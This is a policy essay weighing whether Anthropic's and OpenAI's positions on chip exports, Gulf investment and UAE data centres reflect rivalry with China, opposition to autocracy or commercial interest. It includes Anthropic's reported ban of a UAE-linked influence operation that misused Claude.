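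If the partnership helped liberalise the UAE, as Kwon hopes, it would connect these two aims. American leaders had similar hopes when they opened up trade with China around 2000, but China's government became more repressive. The UAE is smaller and relies more on the United States, so the result could be different, but there's little evidence of that yet. OpenAI could argue more modestly that the UAE is authoritarian but will buy AI from someone, and that American companies will protect the technology better than Chinese ones would. This security argument is coherent and doesn't require calling the partnership democratic.

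A policy that was really about democracy would probably start with countries other than the United Arab Emirates. The Carnegie Endowment proposes that democracies pool their land, electricity, capital and supply chains to build AI infrastructure. It accepts that no single democracy, including the United States, can build it all, and this supports OpenAI's general case for foreign partners. But that case doesn't show why one of the largest sites should be in Abu Dhabi. The emirate's capital and electricity explain that choice better than its form of government does.

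OpenAI's case is more credible because it has published security conditions for foreign partnerships, applies its rules against mass surveillance and persecution to its models everywhere, and plans to train its most important models in the United States. But it isn't known to have published the specific security terms for Abu Dhabi or a limit on how much of its computing it will place in any one authoritarian country.

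OpenAI also has no known public list of events that would make it withdraw from the UAE. The list might include an order to hand over a dissident's conversations or to give a security agency special access. A promise to withdraw over such events would be believable only if OpenAI had enough spare capacity elsewhere to serve its foreign customers and was willing to give up its contracts with the Emirati state and perhaps future investment from MGX.

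## China rivalry, concern about autocracy or commercial interest

A company can give coherent reasons for a policy it adopted for other reasons. Rivalry with China, concern about autocracy in general and commercial interest could each explain what Anthropic and OpenAI have said and done about chips and the Gulf.

A lab that cares mainly about rivalry with China should want to keep chips from China and anyone likely to pass them on. It should accept a Gulf monarchy as a customer, host or investor once that monarchy sides with the United States. A lab that objects to autocracy in general should apply limits to the Gulf states as well, even where those limits do nothing to slow China. A lab that puts its business first should back controls that cost it little or hurt its competitors, and drop its objections when they become expensive.

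Much of the record is consistent with all three motives. A lab might ask Washington to keep chips from China because it wants the US to stay ahead, because it opposes autocracy, or because it has Chinese competitors. Gulf deals are a better test of whether a lab is more concerned about China or autocracy, because the UAE is an autocracy that mostly sides with Washington. Commercial interest is easiest to rule out when a lab does something that loses it money.

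| Observation | Anthropic (best fit) | OpenAI (best fit) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries named as threats | China, but no Gulf state (rivalry) | China, but no Gulf state (rivalry) |
| Large data centres in the Gulf | Says it lobbied against them, and has none (autocracy or commercial) | Main customer of Stargate UAE (rivalry or commercial) |
| Gulf state money | Refused a Saudi buyer in 2024; took money from QIA and MGX from 2025 (commercial) | Took MGX's money from 2024 (rivalry or commercial) |
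| Customers under authoritarian control | Bars Chinese-owned companies everywhere, but apparently not Emirati state firms (rivalry) | Not available in China; sells to Abu Dhabi's government (rivalry or commercial) |
| Misuse linked to a Gulf government | Banned the accounts and published the case (autocracy) | No known case |
| July 2026 easing for the UAE | No known public reaction | No known public reaction |

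### Threats, data centres and money

Both labs warn about authoritarian governments in general, but their specific requests focus on China. In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic imagines Chinese AI companies competing for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". The other autocracies would presumably buy American AI, which would be a good outcome for beating China but a mixed one for weakening autocracy.

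Anthropic's opposition to very large data centres in the Gulf is better evidence of a general concern about autocracy. Its public requests in April 2025 were all about China, but in January 2026 Amodei warned that undemocratic governments could seize very large data centres and use the AI in them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reported that MGX joined Anthropic's funding round a month later as a co-lead investor. A chief executive intent on pleasing the fund would probably not have given that warning. Still, Amodei named no Gulf country, and Anthropic had little to lose by opposing Gulf sites because OpenAI was the lab that had one.

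Rivalry with China could explain OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi, because the site ties the UAE to American suppliers. Commercial interest explains it equally well, because the site brings OpenAI computing capacity and customers and pleases an investor. Concern about autocracy is a weaker explanation. OpenAI's rules against mass surveillance and persecution apply in the UAE, but OpenAI has not said what would make it leave, as a lab worried about its host probably would have. Jason Kwon hopes that engagement will liberalise such governments, but this is hard to test because, on that view, both staying out and moving in can count as opposing autocracy.

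OpenAI also supported fewer conditions on chip exports as its plans abroad grew. In March 2025 it wanted countries to commit to democratic principles in return for the best access to chips. By May, the month it announced Stargate UAE, Altman welcomed the end of the whole system. Commercial interest predicts that change, but not the doubts Altman expressed that August about whether chip controls on China worked, since weaker Chinese competitors would help OpenAI. Those doubts may have been sincere.

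Anthropic's handling of Gulf money is the part of its record that is hardest to explain by principle, and it is what one would expect from a company guided by commercial interest. In 2024, the founders refused to let a Saudi buyer purchase FTX's Anthropic shares, which cost Anthropic nothing because the proceeds were going to FTX's estate. In 2025, when Anthropic wanted capital for itself, Amodei told staff that "we gain a very large benefit" from access to Gulf money, according to The Intercept.

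Rivalry with China explains why Anthropic accepted Gulf money, but not why it refused Saudi money while letting the UAE's Mubadala buy shares. Concern about autocracy explains that difference slightly better, since Saudi Arabia has by far the lowest freedom score of the three Gulf states and Anthropic is not known to have sold it shares directly. But any rule based on that concern was lenient, because it allowed investment from Qatar and the UAE.

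OpenAI isn't known to have turned down any Gulf fund, so it has no similar reversal to explain. Semafor reported that by June 2026, MGX's stakes in both labs and in xAI had given the UAE more private-market exposure to the AI race than any other Gulf state had.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic had long barred companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from its commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Some kept using Claude through subsidiaries set up in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any organisation controlled, through its ownership, from a place where Anthropic does not permit its products, wherever that organisation operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a place, according to Anthropic's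 *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025).

Anthropic therefore bars a Singaporean firm that is 51% Chinese-owned. A firm that is exactly half Chinese-owned falls just below the threshold, but Anthropic could still bar it if its Chinese owner controlled it in some other way. Longer chains of ownership are less clear. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean holding company that owns 60% of a German firm, the Chinese company's economic share of the German firm is only 36%, but it controls the German firm through the holding company. The general test of control would presumably cover that case.

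Anthropic gave several reasons for the ban:

- authoritarian governments like China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if the people running those companies object;
- subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that end up serving hostile armed forces and intelligence services;
- they could use Claude to improve their own models, for example by distillation;
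- they could use it to compete globally with technology companies from the United States and its allies.

The point about competition is openly commercial, and distillation harms Anthropic's business as well as American security. But the ban also cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to an Anthropic executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). That is a substantial sum, though small beside the $13 billion that Anthropic raised that same month from investors including Qatar's QIA.

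Dawn reported that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, so Semafor cannot be quite right that this was the first time an American AI company had limited sales there. The new part was a rule covering Chinese-owned companies in other countries, which OpenAI is not known to have.

The ban appears not to affect Emirati state firms. It depends on where a company's owners are based, so a firm such as G42 would be barred only if Anthropic did not permit its products in the UAE. Anthropic names only China in the announcement, and internet records showing that G42 and MGX set up access to Claude suggest that the company allows Emirati customers. The ban does not cover a customer's investments, so Lunate, the Abu Dhabi vehicle that took over G42's stake in ByteDance, could hold those shares and still be eligible.

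Anthropic's first reason for the ban would still apply to the UAE. G42 could hardly refuse a request from Emirati intelligence, because its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. But Anthropic regards China as an adversary of the United States and evidently does not regard the UAE as one. Rivalry with China therefore explains the scope of the ban much better than a general objection to authoritarian control.

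### An influence operation linked to Emirati officials

A year later, Anthropic reported that people working for the government of one of its investors had misused Claude. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, its September 2026 threat report, describes an influence operation that Anthropic linked "with high confidence" to UAE government officials. The headline about missile and influence projects in the region did not make clear that the disclosure implicated the Emirati government.

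One person ran the operation on a private platform, using Claude to maintain a persona called "Deadshot". In hundreds of sessions, a master file gave Claude the same mission of helping to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The Brotherhood is a Sunni Islamist movement founded in Egypt in 1928. Much of the work concerned Sudan, where UN experts and others have accused the UAE of backing the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces in the civil war. Abu Dhabi denies this, according to Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026).

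The operator:

- ran about 300 fake influencer accounts on social media;
- created a front organisation that copied a real Swiss group's identity and published human rights reports written for the state;
- wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, making sure that neither speech mentioned the UAE;
- built files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists;
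- compiled dossiers on UN special rapporteurs who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

The master file named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic could not confirm that any of the testimony or dossiers reached their audiences. It banned the accounts, built tools to detect the same pattern of behaviour and gave other companies technical details to help them recognise the network.

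Bans of this kind have limits. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company had seen some actors switch to open-source models when its safeguards hindered them, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Mali's government, for example, ended up using other companies' models to run a surveillance platform that a consultant had built with Claude.

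Anthropic published the Emirati case two months before its stock market listing, and risked offending a government whose national security adviser chairs MGX. MGX still bought more shares in the listing. A company that cared only about its business could have banned the account quietly, so publishing the case is fairly good evidence that Emirati money had not bought Anthropic's silence about Emirati abuses.

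Anthropic treated the UAE more leniently than China. It bars Chinese-owned companies as a precaution, because their government could force them to misuse Claude. It had evidence that Claude had actually been misused for Emirati officials, but it isn't known to have restricted other Emirati state customers or asked MGX to stay out of the listing. A company worried mainly about autocracy would have had good reason to at least restrict those customers.

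Anthropic's threat report describes another case from the region. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a platform for sorting social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. It tied the work to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, and thought the likely customers were Arabic speakers in the Gulf. It named no customers, so the case is not evidence against a particular government. But it shows that a Gulf state might get surveillance tools built with Claude from a contractor, without opening an account itself.

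OpenAI is not known to have published any findings of Emirati misuse of its models, but that may be only because it has found none. It does look for operations of this kind, and one of its tips led Anthropic to a network of fake political accounts in Kenya.

### The charge of cynicism

The Intercept published its article soon after Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, and the September disclosure strengthened its case. The charge is most persuasive as one about candour. Anthropic tells lawmakers and the public that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments will use it for repression. Its paper did not mention that one such government owned part of the company. Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023 as a dedicated AI investment fund, and news reports and academic research have linked the fund's chairman to the hacking of dissidents' phones. Amodei had admitted privately that Gulf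 investment would benefit dictators. On this view, Anthropic wants other companies to follow its principle but exempts itself.

Anthropic could have answered much of this by disclosing the stake in the paper and explaining why it thought the money was acceptable. It declined to comment to The Intercept.

The article is less convincing when it suggests that Anthropic does not object to AI surveillance itself, because the United States uses it too. Amodei called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda by democracies "bright red lines" in his January essay, and he argued that some large-scale uses of AI for surveillance should count as crimes against humanity. Anthropic also refused to drop its limits on surveillance when the Pentagon demanded it. That dispute was a marketing advantage, as The Intercept says, but Anthropic could not have been sure of that beforehand.

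Matthew Tokson infers from the Emirati stake that Anthropic's arguments are cynical, and he places the UAE alongside China "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". He thinks the company uses nationalist rhetoric to avoid regulation. He argues that Washington is less likely to regulate AI companies if they can persuade the public that their profits are a matter of national security.

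This explanation suits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI's March 2025 submission invoked China when discussing state AI laws and copyright, both of which could constrain its business. Anthropic, by contrast, argued in its May 2026 paper that a close race with China would make governments reluctant to regulate AI and that a bigger lead would leave more room for safety. Amodei also wrote that some binding government action would be necessary, and he listed AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power. An insincere company could make the same arguments, but they would be an odd way to seek lighter regulation.

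The stake is also weaker evidence of cynicism than Tokson implies. If, to use invented figures, a cynical lab had a 90% chance of taking Emirati money and a sincere lab that feared falling behind had a 60% chance, someone who began undecided, at 50%, should raise their estimate that the lab is cynical to 60%. If a cynical lab also had a 40% chance of giving up its Chinese-owned customers and a sincere one had an 80% chance, taking both facts into account, and treating them as independent, lowers the estimate to 43%. Someone who thinks a sincere lab would almost never take the money will reach a much harsher conclusion. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how a sincere opponent of autocracy would behave when short of capital.

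### Why an opponent of autocracy might put China first

Such an opponent could reasonably be far more worried about China than about the UAE. Amodei ranks possible threats by their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression, and China scores high on all three. The CCP governs about 1.4 billion people, while the UAE has roughly 11 million. China's armed forces are already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic's May paper. China also exports surveillance technology that helps autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. The UAE could use AI to repress its residents and interfere abroad, as the Deadshot operation shows, but it has no prospect of dominating major powers.

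China and the UAE differ most in their ability to lead in AI. Amodei expects each generation of AI to help design the next, so the leading country might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. A government that only runs other people's models cannot gain a lead this way. If he is right, even a small reduction in China's chance of taking the lead could matter more than a large improvement in how the UAE uses AI.

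This is a good reason to campaign mostly against China, but it doesn't make support for other autocracies harmless. Amodei wants to stop governments from using AI to entrench autocratic rule, even if none of them dominates the others. That principle applies to small monarchies as well as large dictatorships. His ranking can justify taking Emirati money if the money does more to keep democracies ahead than to strengthen the UAE's rulers. It was more plausible that the money met this condition in 2025 than at the 2026 listing.

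In a passage quoted in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI, the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller doubt that Chinese internet infrastructure makes governments more repressive unless they have "already embraced authoritarianism". If the same is true of AI, Chinese exports are less dangerous to democracies than Anthropic fears. But the Gulf monarchies are already authoritarian, so this is no reason to worry less about how they would use American AI.

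### The July 2026 easing as a test

Amodei considers countries like the UAE a lesser risk partly because they do not produce leading models. The July 2026 rule slightly weakens that assumption. G42 can now buy millions of AI chips, according to Just Security, and Gulf officials had hoped that access to the best chips would let local companies train frontier models. But a shortage of AI specialists is likely to hold the UAE back for some time. Only around 15% of its AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States.

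All three explanations give Anthropic a reason to object to the rule. Chinese companies might find it easier to rent chips in the UAE, the Emirati armed forces could buy them without a licence, and OpenAI received an exemption that Anthropic did not. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to welcome the rule, but also a reason to worry about it if it cared about China or autocracy. Neither lab's public response is known, and either may have lobbied in private, so the episode does little so far to distinguish between the explanations. An application from Anthropic to join the list of exempt companies would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest that the company had abandoned its objection to building in the Gulf.

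The UAE's ambassador welcomed the change, while Just Security complained that Washington had given away control over compute, one of its most valuable geopolitical assets. It expected Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for similar treatment. If Washington agreed, the labs would face the same choices in countries with worse human rights records than the UAE's.

### Who gains from scarce chips

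Both labs gain when China has fewer chips, because Chinese labs compete with them around the world. They also lose few sales, since neither offers its products in China. Nvidia loses sales directly, and other American companies may lose influence. The disagreement between the labs and Nvidia is therefore unsurprising and does not prove that either side is insincere.

The labs have different commercial interests in the Gulf. OpenAI wants chips in Abu Dhabi because it will use many of them. Anthropic has no site there, so limits on chip exports to the Gulf would hold back a competitor and might leave more chips for American data centres. Each lab took the position that suited it, as the commercial explanation predicts.

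However, limits on chip exports to the Gulf would probably have benefited Anthropic only modestly. The draft agreement of May 2025 would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. If factories were already making as many chips as they could, a ban would have freed those chips for other buyers, and Anthropic would have had to compete for them with Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and others. If it had won a tenth, it would have gained 50,000 a year, enough for about a tenth of a 1-gigawatt site. If Nvidia could have made more chips to meet demand, Anthropic would have gained almost nothing.

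Anthropic also took some risks by defending strict chip controls in 2025. Its stance irked Nvidia and Microsoft, according to The National (2026), and put it at odds with a new administration. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, which gave Anthropic some protection in a quarrel with Nvidia. The damage was limited, since Nvidia and Microsoft both later invested in Anthropic, but Amodei could not have known that when he took the position.

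| Position | Known or likely cost to the lab |
|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses a Saudi buyer (2024) | None, because FTX's estate was selling the shares |
| Anthropic backs strict chip controls | Friction with Nvidia, Microsoft and the administration |
| Anthropic bars Chinese-owned customers | Low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue |
| Anthropic builds no data centres in the Gulf | Some computing capacity; amount unknown |
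| Anthropic publishes the Emirati influence case | Risk of offending an investor; no known loss |
| OpenAI supports keeping chips from China | Little |
| OpenAI plans to train its main models in the United States | Perhaps some Gulf subsidies; amount unknown |
| OpenAI bans the use of its models for mass surveillance | Perhaps some government contracts; none known in the Gulf |

Anthropic made the largest known financial sacrifice, and it did so over China. Neither lab is known to have given up a comparable sum to avoid strengthening a Gulf government. Anthropic may have done so by staying out of Gulf data centres, but the cost depends on the terms it could have got there and how quickly it found capacity elsewhere.

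Commercial interest can also shape a company's views without anyone being cynical. Ding notes that several former Biden administration officials who worked on AI policy have joined Anthropic. They may well support chip controls for reasons unconnected with Anthropic's profits. But a company can more easily hire such people and adopt their views when those views do little harm to its business. Adopting them would hurt OpenAI's business much more now that it relies on a site in Abu Dhabi.
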